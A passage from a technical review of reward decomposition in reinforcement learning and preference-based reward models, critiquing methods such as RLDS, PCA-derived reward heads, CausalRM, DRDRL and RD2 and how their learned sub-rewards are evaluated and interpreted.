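The two clear gains are 11.5 and 9.8 points. Terzolo and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much the subtask advantages differ within a group and how far apart the decisive steps are, both of which were greatest in ScienceWorld. But RLDS, unlike plain GRPO, also lets the model reflect on failed attempts and retry them, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the decomposition. The error margins account for the choice of validation examples but not for variation between training runs.

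RLDS is only partly automatic because people decide what the components are. For FrozenLake, Terzolo and colleagues wrote five subtasks and set their weights by hand: 0.35 for planning a path, 0.25 for recognizing holes, 0.15 each for tracking the position and spotting dead ends, and 0.10 for staying inside the grid. Each task's list took several attempts. They recommend subtasks that follow one another in time, because the decisive steps for general skills such as "reasoning" and "tool use" tended to coincide. They give two different lists for DeepResearch, one with "factual accuracy" and "citation practice" and one with "source selection" and "synthesis".

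In the same task, these shares are far from being sub-rewards that correspond to causes. The task's reward is a known sum, with 70% for answer quality and 10% each for citations, format and searching. RLDS adds these terms first and then splits the total according to the model's grades, although the reward program could have reported exactly how much each term contributed.

### Directions of preference

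When developers train a language model on human preferences, no program computes the reward. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose one, and a reward model learns scores that predict their choices. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response $y_1$ wins over $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

Only differences between scores matter, so here the total itself has to be learned before anyone can split it.

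Luo and colleagues look for components with principal component analysis (PCA). This procedure finds the direction in which data vary most, then the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. A network first turns each response into a list of features $\phi$, 2,048 of them in one model. For every pair, Luo and colleagues subtract the rejected response's features from the preferred one's, which gives a difference $z$. The principal directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix

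$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[z z^{\top}]$$

over 550,000 pairs. Each direction $w_k$ then serves as a reward model of its own, a "head" with the score $w_k^{\top}\phi$. For a new user, a handful of comparisons determines how much weight each head gets.

This matrix contains little information about what people prefer, because swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a pair turns $z$ into $-z$, and $(-z)(-z)^{\top} = zz^{\top}$. Luo and colleagues also center the differences, which removes the average difference between preferred and rejected responses and with it much of the evidence of what people liked overall. PCA therefore mostly finds how responses differ. Information about preferences comes from the user's comparisons, and also from the features if the network that computes them was trained as a reward model, as two of the three networks were.

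To link PCA with preference learning, Luo and colleagues approximate the Bradley–Terry gradient with $1-\sigma(t) \approx \tfrac12 + ct$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The constant $c$ is $-\tfrac14$, so with centered data and directions of equal length, the approximate objective is highest where the variance is lowest, while PCA puts the direction with the highest variance first. They call the link approximate, but the negative sign of $c$ suggests that the link gives no reason to expect the leading heads to match preferences.

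### Why perpendicular directions need not mean anything

Suppose responses differ in just two features, detail and formality, and detailed responses tend to be formal. Four comparisons give the differences (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), because some people like detailed, formal answers and others like the opposite. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvectors are

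$$w_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1), \qquad w_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1)$$

with variances of 4.5 and 0.5. One head scores detail plus formality, and the other scores detail minus formality. They are perpendicular and uncorrelated, but neither is "detail" or "formality", although those two are perpendicular as well.

The heads are still useful. Somebody who cares only about detail has the preference $(1,0) = (w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$, so weighting each head by $1/\sqrt2$ recovers it exactly. Any other pair of perpendicular directions could do the same, so fitting new users well doesn't show that the individual heads are meaningful on their own.

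The result also depends on how the network scales each feature. If it encodes detail with numbers twice as large, the leading head weights a unit of the original detail about 4.6 times as heavily as a unit of formality, instead of equally. If the two features were uncorrelated and varied equally, every direction would have the same variance, so PCA would not determine a unique set of heads. The sign of a head is arbitrary, so a "humor" head may just as easily give the duller response a higher score.

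Some heads matched named qualities. Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 heads of a small reward model, and one of them picked the preferred response in 96.4% of comparisons about humor, against 69.0% for a single reward head trained on the same data. The same head tied for best on user-friendliness, and another was best at both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Picking the best of 100 heads on the test data inflates their scores, but it can't explain a result like 96.4%. If all 100 chose independently at random on 80 comparisons, the best would be right about 64% of the time. Smaller leads, such as 96.4% against 94.0% for scientific rigor in a larger model, are weak evidence.

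After five comparisons from a new user, the small model's accuracy averaged 71.4% with a single head, 84.8% with 100 random heads and 90.0% with the PCA heads. Nearly three quarters of the PCA heads' gain over a single head therefore came from having many directions to choose from. In the larger model, the better of two kinds of random head achieved about a third of the gain.

Luo and colleagues did not examine the heads one by one, and they warn that the method doesn't control what a head means. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) nonetheless describes the method as highly interpretable.

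### Separating relevant features from spurious ones

A reward model can learn to give long answers higher scores because people often chose the longer one. The language model then learns to write longer answers. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this with CausalRM, which divides the features of a response into a causal block $z^c$ of 128 numbers and a non-causal block $z^{nc}$ of 512. The reward depends only on $z^c$.

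Training pushes the reward to predict people's choices and the two blocks together to reconstruct the original features. Penalties limit how much information each block carries. An extra network, the adversary, learns to predict the choices from $z^{nc}$. The program reverses the adversary's gradient before passing it back, so that the blocks change in ways that make its predictions worse.

CausalRM therefore splits the features, not the reward. One block of features determines the whole reward and the other contributes nothing. This would be a trivial way to decompose a reward, but it is the intended result here because the purpose is to discard part of the input.

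CausalRM improved accuracy modestly, from 67.9% to 70.1% on familiar mathematics problems and from 83.0% to 85.6% on other mathematics benchmarks. A more direct test changed only the final answer in a solution. When a correct answer became wrong, CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for a standard reward model. It still failed to respond to correctness, the most important feature, in about one case in seven.

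Yang and colleagues also planted a spurious cue in the training data by putting "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In tests where the phrase was equally common in both, CausalRM lost 1.7 points of accuracy on familiar data, compared with 11.4 points for the standard model.

The training loss alone doesn't explain this robustness. If the phrase was added independently to each response, always choosing the response with the phrase, and guessing when both or neither had it, would give the right answer for 80% of the training pairs. Because the phrase predicts which response is preferred, the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal block, where it belongs, and the preference loss pulls it into the causal block. Without information about which cues are spurious, the loss treats useful and misleading cues the same way.

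### What "up to an invertible transformation" leaves open

Yang and colleagues prove that the causal block is identifiable up to an invertible transformation, meaning that the true block can be calculated from the learned one and vice versa. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove similar results in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* and call this property subspace identifiability.

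Such a guarantee says which information is in the block but not how the block's numbers divide it. Suppose people's reward for a response is $r = 2a + b$, where $a$ is accuracy and $b$ is clarity. A network might learn $u = a+b$ and $v = a-b$ instead, which is an invertible change. As with the rotated variables earlier, the reward is additive in the new pair too:

$$r = 2a + b = 1.5u + 0.5v$$

For a response with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the true parts are 2 and 0, while the learned parts are 1.5 and 0.5. Neither $u$ nor $v$ is accuracy, so nobody could correctly label the learned parts individually, even if the theorem's conditions held exactly.

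The conditions in Yang and colleagues' theorem leave even fewer separate components to name. One of them requires $z^c$ to be the smallest summary that predicts the reward as well as possible. If the reward is $2a + b$ plus noise independent of both, where $a$ is accuracy and $b$ is clarity, that summary is the single number $2a + b$, which doesn't keep accuracy and clarity separate.

The theorem also assumes that the data come from several environments in which the spurious features vary, and that the learned block has the same distribution in all of them. CausalRM's loss has no term that compares environments, so training doesn't enforce the second assumption.

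Ng and colleagues replace the environments with information that preference data could supply. In one theorem, somebody names a spurious attribute, such as length, and the method recovers the block of features independent of it. Another theorem requires no named attribute, but several people must judge the responses, and each must care about only some features. If one person's judgments depend on features 1 to 4 and another's on features 3 to 5, the method recovers features 3 and 4 as a block, provided that each person's reward is linear and the features and judgments vary enough. A bias that everyone shares would also end up in that block, because comparisons couldn't distinguish it from a shared value.

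Differences between people can in principle separate more than this. Ng and colleagues adapted their proof from earlier work on learning many tasks at once, which aims to recover each feature individually under stronger assumptions. A single stream of rewards lacks such differences because it records only one combination of the features.

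## How can one tell whether the parts are right and match what people would name?

Outside a few small games, nobody has the correct parts to check a learned split against. Lin and colleagues call DRDRL's decomposition "meaningful", mainly because of what its two channels did in *Seaquest*. Other researchers have relied on heat maps, summary scores or, in Monster-Treasure, the true parts.

### What each kind of evidence can rule out

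These kinds of evidence can reveal different wrong splits. The last column of the table gives an example, for each kind, of a wrong split it would not reveal.

| Evidence | Example | What it can show | A wrong split it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with known parts | RD2 and R-Mask in Monster-Treasure | The error in each part | One that is wrong only in states outside the test |
| Readings of selected trajectories | DRDRL in *Seaquest*, R-Mask in *MsPacman* | Which channel responds in a particular scene | A split by place, if each kind of event has its usual place |
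| Saliency maps | RD2 in *Gopher* | Which pixels affect a channel | One that puts a quarter of an object's reward in the wrong channel |
| Counts of preferred actions | DRDRL in *Seaquest* | Whether channels favour different actions | A split by depth |
| Sub-policies playing alone, live or on video | DRDRL in *Seaquest* | How an agent behaves if it follows one channel | One whose errors are too small to change any action |
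| Saturation scores | Grimm and Singh on Atari | Whether one channel gets nearly all of each reward | A random assignment of rewards to channels |

We can measure how wrong each part is only by comparing it with known parts. The other kinds of evidence can reveal some bad splits, such as one with an empty channel, but many different splits would be consistent with that evidence.

Selected scenes leave a lot to interpretation. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a *MsPacman* scene in which Pacman can evade a ghost by moving down. In the next frame, Pacman has moved down and collided with the ghost, earning a reward of 5. Lu and colleagues then interpret the collision as intended, and they cite the same masks as support for both readings.

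Counts of preferred actions and videos of sub-policies can miss value that ends up in the wrong channel, because they depend only on which action has the highest value. Suppose a channel should assign a value of 1.2 to the submarine going up and 0.7 to it going down. If 0.4 of the value for going up ends up in another channel, the remaining 0.8 is still higher than 0.7. The submarine goes up either way, so the count and the video don't show that a third of the value for going up is missing.

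### A saturated split can still be arbitrary

On Atari, Grimm and Singh report saturation scores of at least 0.94, so one channel received nearly all of each reward. But the score doesn't depend on which channel that was. Suppose a split of the *Seaquest* reward assigns each reward to channel 1 if the submarine's horizontal position is an even number of pixels and to channel 2 if it is odd. Each channel then gets about half of the shark points and half of the diver points, but the saturation is exactly 1.

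With 100 rewarding states and two channels, there are $2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$ fully saturated splits. If the reward in each state comes from either a shark or a diver, only two splits separate sharks from divers, one for each order of the channels.

Grimm and Singh's training objective requires more than saturation, because the agent must also be able to earn each part separately. This requirement doesn't necessarily exclude the even-odd split, since an agent that could steer precisely enough could shoot from even positions only. A network is unlikely to learn such a strange rule, but it could easily learn to separate the left half of the screen from the right, which also gives a perfect saturation score.

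### Saliency maps and the tunnel in *Breakout*

One way to make a saliency map is to blur small areas of the image one at a time and record how much the network's output changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims based on these maps, only 3 of which came with further experimental evidence.

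One of their own tests uses *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known story is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it. In one frame, the saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which seems to support this. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright area should move with the tunnel.

Atrey and colleagues therefore mirrored the wall of bricks, first alone and then together with the ball and the paddle. The bright pattern didn't carry over to the new tunnel in either case. Shifting the bricks to the left made the tunnel less salient, and shifting them to the right made it more salient. The brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was, so the original map was poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general. The test doesn't rule out that the agent sometimes aims at them, because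 it measured the map and not the path of the ball.

Atrey and colleagues' tests in *Amidar*, a maze game, also show that a saliency map can mislead. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers changed the score in four ways, such as fixing it at one value or replacing it with random numbers every few steps. Some changes hurt the agent's play far more than others, but the score's saliency changed over time in almost the same way in each case, so the map didn't show how the agent used the score.

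Enemies also seemed to become more salient as they came closer. In 1,000 recorded frames, distance and saliency were weakly correlated (−0.275) for one of the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was only −0.028. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but don't confirm them.

Atrey and colleagues recommend making hypotheses drawn from saliency maps testable by stating which object is salient, what the agent has learned about it and what behaviour should result. For example, RD2's saliency map for one *Gopher* channel highlights the gopher. A testable version of the usual reading is that the channel has learned to recognise a caught gopher, and so outputs about 0.8 whenever the farmer catches one, anywhere in the garden. An experimenter can test this by repeating the catch at other positions, or by having the farmer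 strike with no gopher there. Atrey and colleagues used a version of the Atari games with an editable game state, but they note that editing the pixels can sometimes work too.

Testing a reward channel is easier than testing an agent's aim, because the channel outputs a number that can be compared with the expected reward. The comparison also catches channels that output the wrong amount. In RD2's published examples, the channel that highlights the gopher outputs only about 0.6 of the 0.8 reward, which the map doesn't show.

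Lu and colleagues cite the *Breakout* result as a reason to build masks into the network. Saulières distinguishes explanations generated after training from those provided by a model that is interpretable by design, and masks are closer to the second kind. A feature with a mask value of exactly 0 cannot affect that channel's predicted reward.

A mask on an Atari screen is also less precise than it looks. Each mask value in R-Mask's network applies to features computed from a $36 \times 36$ pixel window of the $84 \times 84$ screen, almost a fifth of the image, so a bright spot on the farmer may reflect a hole or a gopher nearby. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions about the masks rest on their own subjective assessment.

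### Hiding known parts from the learner

A stronger test uses a game whose true parts are available but hides them from the learner. It could go as follows:

1. Choose a game whose reward code adds up separate parts, and record each part without showing it to the learner. Some parts should be equal in size, and some should occur in the same step, so that the size of the total doesn't identify the event.
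2. Train several networks on the total alone, each from a different random seed, and keep all of them.
3. Collect test steps that include every kind of event, even those a trained agent avoids.
4. Match the channels to the true parts, and report the error of each part.
5. Compare the networks with each other.
6. Test the networks on combinations of events that were missing from training.

The matching is necessary because the order of the channels is arbitrary. When Lu and colleagues averaged R-Mask's Monster-Treasure masks over ten runs, they ordered the channels by hand, with the one that attended more to the treasure first. A fixed rule avoids this judgement. It tries every one-to-one pairing $\sigma$ of channels and parts and keeps the one with the smallest total error:

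$$\min_{\sigma}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r_i - r_{\sigma(i)}\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_i$ is the output of channel $i$ and $r_{\sigma(i)}$ is the true part paired with it. Three channels have 6 possible pairings and eight have 40,320, which a computer can still check quickly.

As an example, take a game in which a coin, a gem and a key each earn 1 and never occur in the same step. All numbers in this example are invented. The three channels always add up to the correct total:

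| Event | Share of steps | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | 30% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gem | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Key | 20% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Comparing each channel with each true part gives these mean squared errors, also invented because they follow from the outputs above:

| | Coin part | Gem part | Key part |
|---|---|---|---|
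| Channel 1 | 0.158 | 0.078 | 0.318 |
| Channel 2 | 0.150 | 0.110 | 0.190 |
| Channel 3 | 0.320 | 0.240 | 0.020 |
| A constant equal to the part's average | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.160 |

The best one-to-one pairing matches channel 1 with gems, channel 2 with coins and channel 3 with keys, for a total error of $0.078 + 0.150 + 0.020 = 0.248$. Naming each channel after its nearest part would instead label both channels 1 and 2 "gem" and leave no channel named "coin". Splitting every reward into equal thirds would give a total error of 0.400, so the learned split looks much better than a trivial one.

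The key channel's error is 13% of the error from predicting a constant, but the figure is 71% for coins and 87% for gems, so these two parts are still badly mixed. Channel 1 outputs 0.9 for a gem, which looks convincing in a selected scene, but it also outputs 0.5 for each coin, and coins are much more common.

Part of the error may come from a shift between parts that leaves the total unchanged, such as adding a function of the agent's position to one part and subtracting it from another. The error is therefore worth reporting both before and after removing the best-fitting shift of this kind. A large gap between the two figures means that the learner found the structure but not the right zero point.

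Researchers can measure agreement between seeds with the same matching rule by putting another network's channels in place of the true parts. Ten networks give 45 pairs to compare. This check doesn't need the true parts, so researchers could run it on any Atari game. If the networks all fit the total but disagree about the parts, most of them must be wrong. Agreement alone doesn't prove they are right, because every network might split *Seaquest* by depth.

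Suppose three sources can each give a reward or not at each time step, which makes eight combinations. The learner trains on the four combinations in which at most one source gives a reward, and is tested on the other four. If the total reward is a sum of the sources' rewards, the correct part for each source stays the same when other sources give rewards at the same time. But a channel that takes the whole screen as input can output something quite different for a combination that was not in training.

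Published tests cover some of these steps. RD2 compares predicted and true parts for four kinds of event in Monster-Treasure. Lu and colleagues score R-Mask's masks and find that their quality varies a lot. However, they report predicted sub-rewards for only one game state.

### Removing one source of reward

Even when the true parts of the reward are unknown, an experimenter who controls the game can remove one source of reward and see which channels change. If they remove only the monster, the monster channel should go to 0 and the treasure channel should not change.

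RD2's published predictions allow a rough version of this test. When the agent reaches the treasure and touches the monster in the same step, the treasure channel outputs 1.92 and the monster channel outputs −1.84. When it only reaches the treasure, they output 1.85 and 0.13. Without the monster contact, the monster channel is 1.97 higher and the treasure channel is 0.07 lower, close to the ideal changes of 2 and 0. The two predictions may come from different positions on the grid, so a proper test would keep the agent and the treasure in the same positions in both cases.

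The test detects a split that puts half of the treasure reward in the monster channel, because removing the treasure from a double event would then change both channels by 1 instead of one channel by 2. But it can't detect a function of the agent's position that has been moved from one channel to the other. If the treasure channel is 3 too high in one corner and the monster channel is 3 too low, removing the monster changes neither error as long as the agent stays in that corner. You can detect such an offset only by comparing the channels with the true parts, or by checking them in a state where the true parts must be 0.

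Removing an object can also change more than the experimenter intended, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. DRDRL's channels predict future returns, and sharks can destroy the submarine. Without sharks, the submarine survives longer and can rescue more divers, so even a perfect diver channel's prediction should change. This problem affects the test less for methods like RD2 that predict the reward of the current step.

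Another version leaves the monster in the game but removes its penalty, and trains new networks on the changed total reward. The treasure part should be the same as before, and the other channel should be empty. This would be an unfair test of RD2, because RD2's losses discourage empty channels and would push the network to divide the treasure reward between channels.

### Location, object, event or purpose

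A correct split can still differ from the one a person expected. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of *MsPacman* with rewards of 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, 20 or more for an edible ghost, and −10 for dying. The table sorts four events from this game in four ways.

| Event | Reward | By location | By object | By event | By purpose |
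|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman eats a normal pill at the top | 1 | Top | Pills | Eating | Clearing the maze |
| Pacman eats a power pill at the bottom | 5 | Bottom | Pills | Eating | Hunting ghosts |
| Pacman eats a ghost at the top | 20 | Top | Ghosts | Eating | Hunting ghosts |
| A ghost catches Pacman at the bottom | −10 | Bottom | Ghosts | Dying | Staying alive |

Every column gives a split that adds up to the total and is fully saturated. The two ghost events belong together when grouped by object, but not when grouped by event. The power pill is food when grouped by object, but it belongs with the ghosts when grouped by purpose, since Pacman eats it to make them edible.

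Definitions of disentanglement don't settle which column is right, because they apply only after someone has listed the factors. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a standard set of artificial images with six factors, such as the object's shape and the colour of the wall. A stricter definition, based on group theory, also starts from a list of separate kinds of change.

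A hidden-component test measures agreement with one list of components. If that list is pills, ghosts and dying, a split by location will fail the test even though its parts are just as real. Researchers could score the same channels against several lists and report which fits best. They could also choose the list to suit how they will use the parts. A designer who wants to lower the reward for eating ghosts needs a ghost channel, not a channel for the top of the maze. For explaining the agent to the public, Septon and colleagues suggest asking users for components that fit their own understanding of the game.

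### What people learn from reward bars

Three sets of experiments tested whether reward decomposition helps people understand an agent. All used reward bars, charts that show how much of each kind of reward the agent expects from an action. Designers supplied and named the components in every case.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory study of 124 students without training in AI. The students watched an agent play a simple strategy game with six kinds of reward, such as those for damaging an enemy fort or a friendly one. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, then saw its choice along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Afterwards they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

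Students who had both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who had neither ($p = 0.005$). The difference between students who saw the bars and those who didn't was also significant ($p = 0.012$), but the difference for saliency maps was not ($p = 0.086$). The results for predicting actions were mixed. At three of the decisions, students with neither explanation did best and those with both did worst, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed them.

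The bars also helped some students find a fault in the agent. It predicted large penalties for harming friendly forts even when it attacked enemies. It had learned its values while still making random moves, some of which hit friends, and the values still included the penalties from those accidents. The eight students who noticed the problem had all seen the bars.

Septon and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 127 participants for a driving game and 159 for *MsPacman*. Participants judged which of two reward components, such as speed and keeping to the right-hand lane, an agent favored, if either. The researchers varied whether participants saw reward bars and whether the scenes were chosen for importance or at random.

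The bars improved participants' answers in both games ($p < 0.02$ for driving and $p < 0.001$ for *MsPacman*). Part of the difference could come from the format, because participants with bars saw still images and the others saw short videos. Septon and colleagues add that the bars may have suited this task too well. The questions were about the same components that labelled the bars, so participants could often read the answers off the bars.

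Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, compared reward bars with videos of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. They used the driving game with three components and asked similar questions. In their first study, each of 115 participants saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 participants saw the bars and the videos separately, then both together.

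| Explanation | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's driving only | 31% | Not tested |
| Videos of the alternative action | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars together | 64% | 63% |

The combination of bars and videos was significantly better than either alone in both studies, and bars and videos did not differ significantly from each other. Participants' opinions didn't match their results. In the second study, 53% ranked the combination last, and confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between explanations in either study.

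These results don't automatically apply to learned components, because participants saw bars already labeled with names like "lane change". Someone has to name a learned channel first, and different people may name it differently. A study could measure this by showing people what each channel responds to, asking them to name it, and counting how often the names agree. Lu and colleagues leave a user study of their own explanations to future work.

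Errors in the split would also show up in the bars. In *Gopher*, RD2's channel for filled holes responds about twice as strongly to a caught gopher as to a filled hole. If that channel were drawn as a bar labelled "holes", someone looking at it after a gopher was caught would conclude that the farmer had filled two holes. The students who noticed the strategy agent's excessive fear could trust that the bars matched the reward types in the game. With learned components, the same pattern might come from the agent or from a bad split, and one can't tell which from the bars alone.

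Asking people whether an explanation is clear would probably not catch such errors, since participants were about equally satisfied with explanations that helped them to very different degrees. A better experiment would give one group the true parts, another the learned parts and a third a wrong split with the same total, such as one that assigns rewards at random. All three groups would predict what the agent does after one source of reward disappears. If the group with the learned parts did no better than the group with the wrong split, the learned parts would have no value as an explanation, even if they looked sensible.

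## Does a learned split make agents learn faster?

A learned split could be useful even if nobody can name its parts, as long as it helps the agent learn. Lin and colleagues report large gains on Atari for both of their methods, and Grimm and Singh report a faster start for agents that use learned sub-policies. In the simplest setting a split changes nothing, so it helps to know where a gain could come from when judging these results.

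### In a table, every split gives the same agent

Take an agent that stores one value for every combination of state and action. With a step size $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, ordinary Q-learning changes the stored value after each step as follows:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $a^*$ is the action with the highest value in the next state. A second agent keeps one table per sub-reward and chooses the global action, so its $a^*$ has the highest sum of sub-values. It changes each table by the same rule:

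$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\big[r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a^*) - Q_i(s,a)\big]$$

Adding up the $n$ updates gives

$$\sum_i Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow \sum_i Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\sum_i r_i + \gamma \sum_i Q_i(s',a^*) - \sum_i Q_i(s,a)\Big]$$

Because the sub-rewards add up to $r$, sub-values that add up to $Q$ before the step still do so afterwards, and both agents choose the same $a^*$. Two agents that start with equal totals, use the same step size and make the same random choices will therefore always take the same actions.

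For example, suppose the agent in Monster-Treasure touches the monster, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The treasure value is 1.0 now and 1.5 for the next global action, and the monster value is −0.5 now and −0.4 for the next. The treasure value rises to $1.0 + 0.1\,(0 + 1.35 - 1.0) = 1.035$, and the monster value falls to $-0.5 + 0.1\,(-2 - 0.36 + 0.5) = -0.686$, so they sum to 0.349. An agent with a single table starts at the combined value of 0.5 and also ends at $0.5 + 0.1\,(-2 + 0.99 - 0.5) = 0.349$.

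This derivation holds whatever the sub-rewards mean, so splitting the reward into equal halves, at random or by its true causes produces the same agent. The result also holds if each value is a weighted sum of fixed features shared by all channels, because the weights then add up as the table entries do.

Any gain from the split itself must therefore arise because the channels use different, smaller inputs, or because a neural network that learns its own features learns better ones when it predicts several things. Extra training updates can also speed up learning, but they would do so even if the split were meaningless.

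### Smaller tables, and what they leave out

Smaller inputs could make learning much faster. Monster-Treasure on a $5 \times 5$ grid has 15,625 states, but each sub-reward depends on only 625 combinations of positions. Two small tables, one for each sub-reward, therefore have 1,250 entries per action, 12.5 times fewer than a full table. What an agent with the small tables learns about the treasure also applies to all 25 monster positions, which an agent with the full table has to learn separately.

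But a small table may be unable to hold the correct sub-value, because the global action depends on the whole state, including the monster's position. Suppose the treasure value is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ when the way is clear and $0.9^3 \times 2 = 1.46$ when the monster forces a two-step detour. A table without the monster's position has one entry for both cases. If the monster blocks the way one time in five, that entry settles at about 1.73.

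This can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose the agent could instead go for a coin whose value is 1.6 wherever the monster is. It should choose the coin when the monster blocks the way to the treasure, but the small table always gives the treasure a higher value. The monster channel doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent avoids the monster on either route and so expects no penalty.

Letting each channel assume its own sub-policy would remove this dependence on what the other channels reward. But it would also bring back the problem that made an agent walk into a wall, where each component's values assumed different future actions. MacGlashan and colleagues make the same point about van Seijen and colleagues' method, Hybrid Reward Architecture. They say it doesn't converge to the best overall policy because each of its values is best only for its own component.

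The environment can also make a sub-value depend on variables that its sub-reward doesn't depend on. For example, the reward for reaching the treasure depends only on the positions of the agent and the treasure. But if there is a gate on the path, the value of walking towards the treasure also depends on whether the gate is open, even for an agent that pursues no other reward.

One reviewer of Lin and colleagues' RD2 paper pointed to this kind of problem by calling the method "dynamics-blind". RD2 selects features that predict the current step's reward and ignores how the state changes afterwards. After reading the reply, the reviewer raised the paper's score and listed the concerns about the use of entropy, the choice of games and how the agent uses the split as resolved, but did not list the concern about dynamics.

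The objection weakens Lin and colleagues' explanation for RD2's speed. They suggest that because each sub-reward depends on a subset of the state, its sub-value can do so too, and so be easier to learn. The gate and the detour show that a sub-value can depend on parts of the state that its sub-reward doesn't. RD2's agent can still learn about the gate when a mask omits it, because the masks apply only to the reward predictors and the agent's action values take the full state as input. But this also means that the agent doesn't benefit from smaller tables, so any gain has to come from how the network learns.

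### What an imperfect total can cost

Learned sub-rewards rarely add up to the observed reward exactly. Let $\hat r$ be their sum, and suppose it differs from the true reward by at most $e$ in every state and for every action. Under any fixed policy, the errors over time then add up to at most

$$e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for the predicted one. Writing $V$ for values under the true reward and $\hat V$ for values under the predicted reward,

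$$V^{\pi^*} \;\le\; \hat V^{\pi^*} + \frac{e}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \hat V^{\hat\pi} + \frac{e}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; V^{\hat\pi} + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the predicted reward. An agent that trains only on the learned sub-rewards therefore loses at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$ in value.

In the four Monster-Treasure predictions that Lin and colleagues published for RD2, the sum of the predicted components differed from the true reward by at most 0.08. If the error were never larger than that and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss in return would be at most $2 \times 0.08/0.1 = 1.6$. For comparison, the treasure is worth 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit rises to 16.

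Most errors reduce the agent's return by much less than the limit, but the loss can come close to it. Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms and then stay in one forever, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.05$. The first room gives no reward, but the learned sub-rewards predict 0.05 per step. The second gives 0.099 per step, but they predict 0.049. The agent picks the first room and loses $0.099/0.01 = 9.9$ in return, just under the limit of 10.

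This calculation depends only on the error in the total, so a split that separates the causes well can still train a worse agent than one that gets every cause wrong, if its total is less accurate.

DRDRL avoids this problem because it trains on the observed total and doesn't need a predicted reward. RD2's agent makes an ordinary update on the observed total and a second update on the learned sub-rewards, so the true reward can correct some of the errors. The problem applies in full when someone trains a new agent on learned sub-rewards.

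### The learning curves for DRDRL and RD2

The main results on Atari come from the groups that developed the methods.

| Agent | Games | Baseline | Runs per curve | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRDRL | Six, including *Seaquest*, *UpNDown*, *Gopher* and *Asterix* | Rainbow | 3 | Better than Rainbow in the tested games |
| RD2 | *Gopher*, *UpNDown*, *Asterix* and *Centipede*, as a reviewer lists them | Rainbow and DRDRL | 3 | Worse at first, then much faster |
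| New agent with learned sub-policies as actions | *Seaquest*, *Assault* and *Pacman* | DQN | 4 | Faster start in two games, but a lower final score there |

Lin and colleagues trained DRDRL for 100 epochs of 250,000 steps each, or 25 million steps. After each epoch, they tested the agent for 125,000 steps, starting the test games with up to 30 idle moves to vary the starting position. They call the improvement over Rainbow significant, but they report it only as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

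Chance alone is unlikely to explain DRDRL's higher average in all six games, because an equally good agent would achieve that only once in 64 attempts. This assumes that nobody chose the games based on their results. If researchers tried twelve games and reported the best six, an equally good agent would look better in all six about 61% of the time.

The meta-reviewer of Lin and colleagues' DRDRL paper asked how they had chosen the six games and whether unconscious bias had played a part, and encouraged them to test more. There is no evidence of biased selection, and they had a reason to choose games with several sources of reward. The RD2 experiments followed that choice, so they don't answer the meta-reviewer's question.

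Lin and colleagues report that RD2 initially performs worse than both baselines, Rainbow and DRDRL, and they attribute this to noise in the early sub-rewards. Once the reward network has learned part of the split, the agent improves much faster and overtakes both. The early deficit fits the calculation above, since an untrained reward network has a large $e$.

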